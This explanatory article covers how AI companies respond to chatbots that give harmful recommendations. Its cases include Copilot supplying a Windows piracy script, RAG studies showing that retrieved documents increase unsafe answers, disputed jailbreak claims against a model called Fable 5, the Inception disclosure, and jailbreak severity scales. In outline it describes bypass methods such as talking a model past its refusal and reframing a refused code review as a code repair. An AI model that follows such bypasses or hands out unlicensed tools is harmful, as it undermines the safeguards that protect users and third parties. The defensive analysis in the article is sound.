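# How companies fix chatbots that recommend unlicensed or harmful actions

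## How an assistant comes to recommend the wrong thing, and what can be changed

AI assistants such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. The company behind an assistant decides which requests it should decline, but the assistant's answers do not always match that decision. Users, journalists and researchers regularly find answers that recommend pirated software, a dangerous act or an unlicensed casino. The casino case is harder than it looks because licensing depends on the country. A patch is any change the company makes to the deployed assistant to stop the reported behaviour, whether or not it retrains the model.

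### Copilot and the Windows 11 script

In early 2025, probably on 25 February, a Reddit user asked Microsoft's Copilot whether there was a script to activate Windows 11. Activation ties a copy of Windows to the licence it needs. Copilot provided a third-party script that skips the licence, explained how to run it and linked to outside sources for the tool, according to Laptop Mag's *Microsoft Copilot just helped me pirate Windows 11*. The method had been public since at least November 2022.

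Other outlets soon got the same answer. The reporter for Neowin's *Want to activate Windows 11 for free?* got direct links to the tool and, after asking for more, a detailed guide. The article concluded that Microsoft did not seem to care. On 27 February, two days after the Reddit post, BGR's *Microsoft Copilot is helping people pirate Windows 11* (2025) and Android Authority's *If you ask nicely, Microsoft Copilot will help you activate Windows 11* (2025) covered the story. Android Authority said that Microsoft had not barred Copilot from answering such questions.

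That guess no longer held by the end of the week. On 2 March, Android Authority added an update pointing to Neowin's *Microsoft silences Copilot so it can no longer help you pirate Windows*. Copilot now refused the Neowin writer's request, saying, "Activating Windows 11 using unauthorized scripts is illegal and violates Microsoft's terms of service." It also recommended legitimate activation and pointed to Microsoft's support page. Neowin reported that arguing with Copilot made no difference.

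The change was less consistent than the headlines suggested. Windows Central's *Microsoft killed Skype, confirmed AI in Call of Duty* (2025), a round-up of that week's news, reports that Copilot refused to answer the original question when the journalist asked it. On 3 March, the same journalist updated his earlier article, Windows Central's *Windows 11 pirates have a new and unlikely ally* (2025), to say that Microsoft had blocked some users, but that he had just asked again and received the old answer, including the script. Microsoft may have been rolling the change out gradually, or the patch may have worked only some of the time, but the coverage doesn't establish which.

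Microsoft had not replied to Laptop Mag by the time of publication, and none of these outlets quotes a company statement about the fault or the change. Their accounts of what Microsoft did are therefore guesses based on Copilot's behaviour. Windows Report's *Copilot will no longer provide you with illegal ways to activate Windows* states that Microsoft "updated the AI model", which is one possibility among several. Windows Central wrote more carefully that Microsoft "appears to have updated" Copilot.

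This was a plain-question failure, meaning that Copilot gave a bad recommendation in reply to an ordinary question, with no attempt to get past its safeguards. Laptop Mag's reporter asked whether a script existed, without any preparatory messages, and Copilot supplied it. Windows Central reproduced the result with the same question. These tests were needed because the Reddit screenshot cut off the start of the conversation and could have hidden earlier messages that prepared Copilot to answer. Some coverage described the failure in words that fit a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting an assistant that gets past its safeguards. TechRadar's *Microsoft quietly updates Copilot to cut down on unauthorized Windows activations* says Copilot was "tricked", and Temsamani, in *Microsoft stops Copilot from helping you pirate Windows*, writes of a "loophole" and a "technique".

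ChatGPT reportedly did better, though the comparison is loose. Neowin found that ChatGPT also refused, even for Windows 95 and Windows XP, but it ran its test after Copilot had begun refusing. Temsamani calls ChatGPT immune without describing a test. TechRadar says that ChatGPT was not generating activation keys, but asking for a key is different from asking for a script. Nobody in this coverage reports asking both assistants the same question on the same day, before the patch. Assistants do differ in this way, as much because of the surrounding product as because of the model.

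### The path of one question

Microsoft (2026) describes that surrounding product in a transparency note for people who use Copilot with a personal account. The note came after the activation case, so some details may have differed in February 2025, but most assistants share the general arrangement.

Copilot combines the user's question with the conversation so far and with the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. Microsoft calls this prompt the "system message", and its sample line tells the model not to provide anything "that could cause physical, emotional, or financial harm". That wording does not clearly cover unlicensed activation. A script from a stranger might carry malware, but breaking a licence agreement is not obviously any of the three harms.

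The whole bundle then passes through several input classifiers. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and can block them. The activation question contained very little for a classifier to flag, since it mentions neither piracy nor any wish to avoid paying. A customer with a valid licence who kept getting an error message could have typed the same question.

Copilot next determines whether the question calls for a web search and which language model should answer. Retrieval is the assistant's use of search results or other documents to compose an answer. In the workplace version, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, Copilot turns the user's prompt into a search query of a few words and sends it to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The model then receives the results together with the question. Microsoft says the consumer version builds such answers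 around "high-ranking content from the web". A page can rank highly for a search about Windows activation scripts because it is exactly what the searcher wants, regardless of its legality. Windows Report's *Copilot blurts out to everyone how to illegaly activate Windows and Office* reports that Copilot cited the activation tool's own page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

The model writes a reply from all this material, and output classifiers check the reply before or as the user sees it. In the activation case, the output showed the problem far more clearly than the input did. It contained the script and, in Windows Central's test, a warning that unauthorised activation may violate Microsoft's terms. A classifier with a rule about piracy would have had ample grounds to flag the reply, but it is not known whether Copilot had such a rule at the time.

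Microsoft can suspend users for serious or repeated violations, and it turns on extra protections for teenagers by default in some versions of Copilot chat. It acknowledges that what is suitable for teenagers varies by geography and culture, and that Copilot may not always fully account for these differences.

A company can intervene at any of these points. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes most of the options from the developer's side, and the last column below applies them to the Copilot case.

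| Part of the assistant | What the company can change | Likely effect on the activation question |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Add or reword an instruction | The model declines and points to official support, most of the time |
| Input classifier | Teach it a new category, or make it block more readily | Stops the question early, along with some from paying customers |
| Retrieval | Exclude a site, or skip the search for certain topics | Removes the cited page; other pages and the model's own knowledge remain |
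| Model | Retrain it, or send the question to a different model | Changes how the model treats this request and similar ones |
| Output classifier | Check replies for the prohibited content | Catches the script itself, however the user phrased the question |
| Account and regional rules | Warn or suspend users; show a notice in one country | Little, since the people asking had done nothing unusual |

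In Anthropic's account, a written policy comes before any technical change, because somebody has to decide that an answer is wrong before a classifier can learn to block it. Companies also combine technical changes. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt for that exchange, which steers the reply without necessarily blocking it. The company can also add a safeguard to the app without changing the model. During the 2024 US election, it put a banner in its Claude app that sent people with voting questions to an authoritative source. Anthropic and an outside institute had already tested when Claude might give outdated information.

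These combinations make it hard to tell from outside what Microsoft changed. The refusals are a small clue, because Neowin, Windows Report and Windows Central each printed a slightly different text. The Windows Central version mentions malware and suggests buying from an authorised retailer. A fixed block message would presumably have been the same each time, so the model was probably composing the refusals itself. A new line in the system prompt, retraining, or the kind of steering Anthropic describes would each produce that pattern. Full retraining is probably the least likely of these, because the change happened quickly.

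### Three causes of a bad recommendation

A chatbot may make a bad recommendation because the model never learned to decline the request, a jailbreak got past a safeguard, or retrieval supplied a bad source. The cause matters because a repair in the wrong place may do nothing.

After its first stage of training, a model continues whatever text it receives and does not refuse requests by default. The developer then trains it further on examples of which requests to answer and which to refuse. Anthropic mentions one tool for this, reward models, which score the main model's answers during training and so push it towards some kinds of reply. This training works best on the requests that someone thought to include. Requests to activate Windows are easy to overlook because they look like customer support, and Windows Report points out that the activation script can also help people whose legitimate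 licence will not activate.

Copilot provided the script even though it could state the rule against using it. When Laptop Mag asked a follow-up question straight after receiving the script, Copilot replied that using it was illegal and against Microsoft's terms. It had not applied that rule when the original question didn't mention it, so adding more information about software licensing would have been an odd fix.

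A jailbreak is a different problem because it gets around a safeguard that already blocks the plain request. According to Neowin, users once tricked ChatGPT into generating Windows activation keys, which it would otherwise have refused to do. In such a case, the developer already has a policy and a working refusal, and needs to extend the refusal to disguised versions of the request. In February 2025, Copilot had no such refusal, at least for this question.

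The least intuitive cause is retrieval. An assistant that draws on published documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), can be less safe than one that relies on its memory. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to each of eleven models, once without documents and once with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, and used another AI model to judge whether the answers were safe. Eight of the eleven gave markedly more unsafe answers with the documents. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta that refused nearly all the questions on its own, went from 0.3% unsafe answers to 9.2%.

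Bad documents explain only part of that rise. Just 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, and about four fifths of Llama-3-8B's unsafe replies came with sets that the researchers had classed as safe. In examples they read, the model used harmless material to give harmful advice, such as turning a passage about police use of GPS trackers into tips on evading pursuit. It also added harmful details from its own training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training did not cover answering helpfully from a set of sources, so the model doesn't refuse as it was trained to, but their experiments do not establish this.

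Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the possible explanations more clearly. They skipped the search step and gave each of five open models a chosen set of Wikipedia articles. The set either included an article with the answer to the harmful question, covered the same topic without the answer, or consisted of random, harmless articles. The figures below are the percentages of 346 harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

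| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

A document that contains the answer raises the figure roughly three- to sixfold in every model. Harmfulness, scored separately, was also highest with such a document in all five models. The results only partly agree with An and colleagues on the effect of harmless documents. With on-topic articles that lacked the answer, harmfulness fell back to about the no-document level or lower in Gemma, Llama and Ministral, but stayed somewhat higher in Qwen and very slightly higher in Phi. The two teams used different questions, judges and model versions, any of which may explain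 the disagreement, but the finding about documents that contain the answer seems reliable.

That condition is also closest to the Copilot case, where the cited page was the tool's own page. The match is imperfect because Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out questions about intellectual property and tested no commercial models, and both teams used Wikipedia, which has less harmful material than the open web. An and colleagues did include two commercial models, and their results differed a lot. Adding documents classed as safe raised the rate of unsafe answers from 3.6% to 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only from 0.3% to 0.7% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

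The most plausible explanation for the activation case is that the search supplied the page and the model had no consistent tendency to refuse. Asking the same question with web search switched off would have helped to separate these two causes, but none of the outlets reports trying it. If the model could give the method from memory, which is quite possible for something public since 2022, hiding the page would have fixed very little.

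### Why this is unlike patching software

Neowin wrote that Microsoft "patched it in no time". The word "patched" suggests a fix like those in ordinary software, where a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and correct them, so that the same input then gives the right result.

No single line of code makes a language model recommend activation scripts. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical values that training adjusted together, and the same values help produce its answers about cooking and tax law. The company wants to remove a tendency, spread through the model, to treat a certain kind of question in a certain way. Assistants also normally pick each word with some randomness, so the tendency affects how likely a bad recommendation is, and the same question can get different answers. Microsoft says in its note that the models are "probabilistic" and that safeguards may occasionally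 fail to block a harmful prompt or reply.

Even a rare bad answer is likely to reach someone when many people use a chatbot. Suppose a patch cuts the bad answer from every attempt to one attempt in a hundred, and that attempts are independent. If a hundred people each ask once, the chance that at least one of them still gets the bad answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company's report of a 99% reduction and a journalist's report that the fault is still there could therefore both be true.

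A related problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a CV. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries so that the database never treats the typed text as a command. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, because the model does not separate instructions from data and only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it. Filtering for known phrases does not solve the problem either, since an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

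Nobody injected anything into Copilot, so only the argument's point about wording applies. A filter for the exact question on Reddit would have missed the next person's version of it, since people who ask in good faith vary their phrasing without trying.

Some researchers think the comparison with software can still work. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) argue that major model updates are expensive and rare, which leaves known gaps open in the meantime. Their patch is a short learned prefix that the company attaches to everything the model reads. The prefix steers the model towards the behaviour of a safer reference model, and adds about 0.003% to the number of parameters in Llama 2, an older Meta model. Arif and colleagues report improvements on toxicity, bias and the refusal of harmful requests comparable to those of models with stronger safety training.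 A company could distribute the prefix like a software patch, but it works by shifting probabilities, so it does not correct a fault the way a programmer corrects a line of code.

Parts of an assistant are ordinary software, however, and behave predictably. David C recommends relying on these parts wherever possible, because a fixed rule outside the model does not depend on what the model predicts. A rule that drops one web page from Copilot's search results will drop it every time, but it will not block a copy of the script at another address or a version that the model can reproduce from memory.

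## Receiving a report and reproducing the problem

Microsoft could change the activation answer only after somebody noticed it. A company that receives a report has to reproduce the result and work out which part of the assistant caused it. The difficulty depends a lot on who sent the report and what they included.

### Where reports come from

The Copilot fault first became public through a Reddit post. When someone reports a fault on social media, other people can try the same question within minutes. But posters write for other users and tend to leave out details that an engineer would want. A post also shows the bad answer to people who want it.

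Journalists ask the company about the problem directly, but they don't always get an answer. Microsoft didn't answer Laptop Mag, for example. Anthropic replied when a reporter asked about a claimed jailbreak in June 2026, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* gives the company's reasons for disputing the claim.

When a chatbot gives a bad answer to a plain question, the feedback button under the answer is probably the best way to report it. The button usually sends the conversation along with the complaint, so the user doesn't have to describe what happened. However, the user seldom learns what the company did about the complaint.

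A bug bounty is a standing offer to reward outsiders who report security faults under published rules. Companies have often excluded jailbreaks because they give the user text that the company did not want to supply, whereas an ordinary security fault might let an attacker read other customers' data. Researchers therefore have to check the rules for each product. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies, where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model. An unlicensed casino recommendation is not a cyber jailbreak, so somebody who found Claude making one would have to report it another way.

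Coordinated disclosure suits a flaw that affects several companies at once. The researcher tells an intermediary, which notifies the companies privately and publishes later. The CERT Coordination Center, a long-established security group at Carnegie Mellon University, followed this process for *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The center credits David Kuszmar with reporting the first jailbreak, which he named Inception, and Jacob Liddle with reporting the second. It notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April, which gave the companies 17 to 50 days' warning. The center described both techniques only in outline and said that affected companies had changed their services, but it printed a statement only from DeepSeek.

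Governments also report problems, sometimes before release. According to Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards. Red-teaming means trying, with authorisation, to make a system fail so that the developer can fix the failures. After the launch, the White House produced a report about a Fable jailbreak. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic later promised designated government partners more early access to future models that are materially more capable.

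### What a useful report contains

The most important part of a report is the whole conversation, copied as text from the first message. Paraphrasing the question can change the result, and an earlier message may have been the main cause of the bad recommendation. If the assistant cited web pages, the report should include those links, because search results change.

A report should give the exact app or website, the type of account and, if the screen shows it, the model version, because several products can share an assistant's name. The workplace and consumer versions of Copilot, for example, can have different settings and protections.

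The model a user selected may not be the one that wrote the answer, because some products use fallback, sending a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. SecurityWeek explains that requests to Fable 5 in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology go automatically to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

A date and time let the company match the report to whatever it was running then. The Copilot answer changed within a week, so an undated screenshot from that period could show the product before or after the patch. The country and language can affect the rules and the search results. The reporter should also list any settings that alter the answer, such as web search, saved memories and custom instructions.

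The last item is the number of attempts, including those that didn't reproduce the problem. "It gave me the script in three of ten new conversations" is much more informative than "it gave me the script". People tend to save only the striking answer, which makes an occasional fault look constant.

### Why one screenshot proves little

A genuine screenshot can still mislead. The Reddit screenshot of Copilot, for instance, left out the start of the conversation. Screenshots also don't show how many times the user tried before getting the response, and anyone can edit them.

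Even an unedited answer can contain false information about the assistant. People who claim a jailbreak sometimes publish what they say is the system prompt, but a model can invent a convincing one. DeepSeek told the CERT Coordination Center that its model had invented the "system prompt" and "internal parameters" in the reported example, but accepted that the report showed a jailbreak. A claimed leak would be more credible if the same text appeared in several separate conversations, since an invented prompt would probably vary.

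To reproduce the problem, the tester first opens a new conversation in the same product, with the same settings and wording, and asks the question several times. If the bad answer appears, the tester can reword the question slightly to see whether the fault depends on one phrase. The tester then changes one condition at a time and compares the results.

| What the tester changes | What a different result suggests | What could mislead the tester |
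|---|---|---|
| Turns off memory and custom instructions | Saved information about the user shaped the answer | Some apps keep such information in more than one place |
| Turns off web search | Retrieval contributed to the answer | The page itself may have been harmless |
| Changes the region | A local rule or local search results made the difference | Hiding one's location may not change the country on the account |
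| Uses the developer interface instead of the app | The cause lies in something the app adds, such as its system prompt | The interface may run a different model version |

Suppose an engineer had asked Copilot the activation question twenty times with search on and twenty times with it off, and had received the script eighteen times with search and four times without. Search would clearly have been contributing, but the model could also produce the script without it, so hiding the page would have fixed only part of the problem.

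That result would still not prove that the page contained the script. An and colleagues found that harmless documents can also make a model answer unsafely. The engineer should read what the search returned, then run the question again with search on and only the suspect page removed.

The developer interface, or API, lets a programmer send text to the model without using the consumer app, but safeguards may still apply. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) notes that Anthropic tells developers in its documentation to expect refusals from classifiers when they use Fable 5 through the API. If the app refuses a question and the API answers it, the app's system prompt is a plausible cause. If both give the bad answer, the cause is probably in the model or in a safeguard they share.

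Outsiders can learn only a limited amount from these comparisons. The company can look up which model replied, what the search returned and whether a classifier flagged anything, if it kept the records. Its account of a disputed report is therefore better informed than anyone else's, but it is also hard for outsiders to check.

### The disputed claim against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Shortly afterwards, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaks, wrote on X that they had "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents together to obtain useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny published screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt. VPNCentral reports that Anthropic has not confirmed the prompt is genuine.

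Anthropic rejected the claim. It told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general, public information that gave no meaningful help towards real harm. Anthropic believed Pliny's method got the model to continue after it had refused, which is a known weakness of nearly all large language models. The strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, so persuading the model does not switch them off. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had got past these safeguards to produce dangerous material.

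The first of these reasons would be decisive for the outputs it covers, and Anthropic is in a good position to know whether it is true. Fallback could explain it, since a user might mistake an Opus 4.8 answer for a Fable 5 one, but Anthropic's reported comments don't say which model produced the outputs. A specialist could compare the remaining answers with published sources to check whether they were already public. Nobody outside the company can check the usage review, which would miss any misuse its methods can't detect.

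Part of the disagreement is about the word "jailbreak". Anthropic's spokesperson reserved it for methods that bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. When Anthropic later proposed a way to rate jailbreaks, it used the word more broadly, saying that some "only unblock minor undesirable behaviors". By that definition, talking a model out of a refusal is a jailbreak even if the result is harmless. Pliny could have done that while the classifiers for weapons and cyberattacks worked as designed.

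Counts from other testers have the same ambiguity. 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, says 11 of them worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. It had less time to test Fable 5 because Anthropic suspended access, so the drop probably overstates the improvement. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of prohibited behaviours. That is consistent with 0DIN's count, because each of the 11 could be a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks only one or a few specific behaviours.

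The White House's complaint was separate, although some coverage treats the two as one. VPNCentral reports that Anthropic at first said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. By 16 June the company had a written report, which it showed to Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security. According to her account in The Atlantic, quoted on Willison's technology blog (2026), Fable refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but complied when the testers asked it to fix the code, and they then did some further steps by hand. Moussouris, who said Anthropic was not paying her, called this "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence.

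Her interpretation is plausible because repairing code is a normal job for such a model. But a repair can also reveal where the weakness was, so refusing the first request achieved little. The testers had reproduced a real difference in behaviour, and the remaining argument was about whether it mattered.

### Reports that go unanswered

Someone who reports a problem can follow the procedure and still not get it fixed. *Anthropic* (2026), published in December by the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, relays a complaint from a researcher who had described seven jailbreaks in July with colleagues from Carnegie Mellon's CERT. Two of the jailbreaks worked on Claude. He says he reported both to Anthropic and that the company marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, he tried one again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He says his messages about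 it went unanswered.

The jailbreak was Inception, which the CERT Coordination Center had credited to Kuszmar. The Greek article also links to an essay in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. AInauten's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, which summarizes that essay, names Kuszmar as the researcher. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the stock-market debut to 19 November 2026. Kuszmar's retest therefore came about twenty months after the center first notified Anthropic.

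Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly, so this account gives only one side. "Resolved" might mean that engineers fixed the fault in the model of the time and it returned in a later model, or only that somebody closed the ticket. Either way, rerunning the original prompts would have exposed the problem with little effort. Companies can do this with a regression test, a stored set of past failures that they rerun after every change.

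Private reports sometimes work. Willison describes a paper in which researchers extracted hidden reasoning from several companies' models. All the companies acknowledged the researchers' report, and the researchers could not repeat the attacks afterwards.

Some findings never reach the companies. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that some people keep new jailbreaks to themselves. In July 2026, one researcher announced that he was withholding a technique said to work on all leading models. The announcement gives attackers little to use, but other researchers cannot test the claim, and the companies cannot fix the fault unless he tells them about it privately.

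### Private disclosure or publicity

The argument for reporting problems privately is that criminals also read public reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes research by the security company Cato Networks into a Russian-speaking criminal. On 31 March he posted methods on a forum for getting past Claude's safeguards, and by 21 June he was marketing an automated tool for finding weaknesses in websites. Twelve days after Fable 5's release, he said that one of the tool's prompts was derived from a leaked system prompt for that model. Cato argues that knowing a system prompt's exact wording helps an attacker work around each clause.

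This is reasonable evidence that published material gets reused quickly, but the claim about the leaked prompt comes from the seller's own advertising. He had also published the earlier methods himself, so researchers could not have stopped him by being more discreet.

The argument for publicizing a fault is that a private report gives the company little reason to hurry. Copilot's answer changed within days of the press coverage. Users and business customers also need to know about a fault to decide whether to rely on the product. But publicity doesn't guarantee a repair. Futurism reports that researchers at Ben-Gurion University found that a jailbreak still worked on many leading models more than seven months after its discovery.

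Whether to publish a failure depends largely on what publication would add. If a plain question triggers the failure, there is no secret technique to protect and people will keep running into it by accident, so keeping quiet protects hardly anyone. Publishing a working jailbreak for a dangerous subject, however, would give attackers the prompts they lack. In that case it is usually better to report the problem privately with a fixed publication date, then publish an account that names the affected products but leaves out the prompts. The CERT Coordination Center did roughly this with Inception. Kuszmar's later complaint suggests that the original reporter should also retry the same prompts before anyone calls the matter resolved.

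## Rating severity and choosing how fast to act

Once a company has reproduced a fault, it has to decide how soon to fix it. For ordinary software, security teams often start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent when the dispute over Fable 5 began in June 2026. Anthropic published a draft of one in early July, just after putting the model back on sale.

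### Anthropic's draft scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which Anthropic calls "informational", through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. The rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of attack code. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
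- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, since capability gain already covers skill in hacking.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, can score 0.

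The rater starts with capability gain. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

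The rater may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it. A narrow or unreliable technique might still have exposed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak might have no near-term fix, or it might become much more dangerous when combined with another open fault. The ban on lowering the level stops a company from marking down an inconvenient total, but a company that wanted a low rating could still argue for low scores on each axis.

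Discoverability makes the rating depend partly on who knows about the technique. If a confidential method leaks, its score rises even though the model hasn't changed. A company that rates a privately reported jailbreak low because few people know about it should probably still fix it soon, since it can't control when someone else finds or publishes the method.

### How Log4Shell changes level

Capability gain also changes with time. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021.

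If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could, the attacker would have gained a way into systems around the world that nobody knew to protect. Anthropic therefore treats this case as more severe than the same model behavior today, when the attacker would learn about a famous flaw that every scanner already detects. Today, the capability gain would be zero, so the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

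This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains, but it makes one company's rating depend on how careful its rivals are. If a freely available model will do a task on request, an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that gets a better-protected model to do it. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tested a range of models on 1,849 cyber misuse prompts in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two did so less than 1% of the time.

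If companies counted only the harm a jailbreak adds beyond what other companies' models already allow, every company could rate its own jailbreaks at zero. Each rating would be correct for that model alone, since attackers could switch to another model if it were fixed, but the ratings would understate the danger from all the models together.

### Two other sets of axes

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released Version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Tom's Hardware calls the two documents "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's. The Forum kept the moving baseline and the four main ideas but renamed some of them.

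The changes are mostly in the scoring. The Forum scores every axis from zero to three. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and discovery measure likelihood. The severity and likelihood scores add up to a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, presumably so that a well-known, easy technique can't earn a high rating when it adds very little to an attacker's capabilities.

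The Forum's top score for capability gain, a three, also has a different meaning. It means the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could with no safeguards. That works for a very capable model but could be confusing for a weak one, because a jailbreak might remove every safeguard and still give an attacker nothing that other tools don't provide, which is the definition of a zero.

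The Forum also says that a fault scoring zero may still be harmful, but that the company should deal with it through its usual policies and security ratings. One example is a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic until the site stops working. Criminals already sell such attacks, so the jailbreak scores zero unless it produces a better attack than those already on sale. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

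The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had proposed another four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) is advice to the US government and gives no formula for combining the axes.

| What the rater asks | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an attacker gain? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
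| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality, including subjects other than hacking |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | Partly covered by diffusion |
| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Does it last through a long task? | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is the most useful addition. It separates a jailbreak that works for one reply from one that keeps working through a long conversation, or while the model acts on its own over several steps. An attack on a company's network takes many steps, so a technique that fails after one answer leaves the attacker to do most of the work. Anthropic covers some of this under breadth, reasoning that a broader technique is more likely to work at every step, but a broad technique could still stop working quickly.

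### From a rating to a deadline

A severity level alone doesn't determine how many days a company has to act. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research which found that choosing software flaws to fix by their CVSS severity score alone was no better than choosing them at random. CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it, whether the affected system is open to the internet or whether an attacker could automate the attack. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and moved to a decision process that considers more of the context.

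Satter (2026), in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber*, reports that in June CISA cut the deadline for federal officials to deal with serious vulnerabilities to three days, citing threats from AI.

Context matters at least as much for a jailbreak. One that works on a customer-service chatbot may produce embarrassing text, while the same technique could do real damage through a model that controls a company's servers. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft takes a similar view and thinks a company should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. Neither Anthropic's draft nor the Forum's has an axis for what the model is connected to, so whoever deploys the model has to add one. Resilient Cyber doubts that many will, since most organisations never adjusted their CVSS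 scores either.

Before it sets a deadline, a company therefore also needs to know at least whether people are already using the technique and what the affected product can do. It can also set separate deadlines for containing a fault and for repairing it properly. For now, AI companies make these decisions alone. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* draws on the experience of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. The companies listen to FAR.AI's findings, but they dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

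### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government made one of these decisions for Anthropic, which had released Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model, on 9 June. According to CNAS, US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Resilient Cyber mentions only Amazon, whose researchers allegedly got the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them.

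On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including some of its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. CNAS says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the reported technique.

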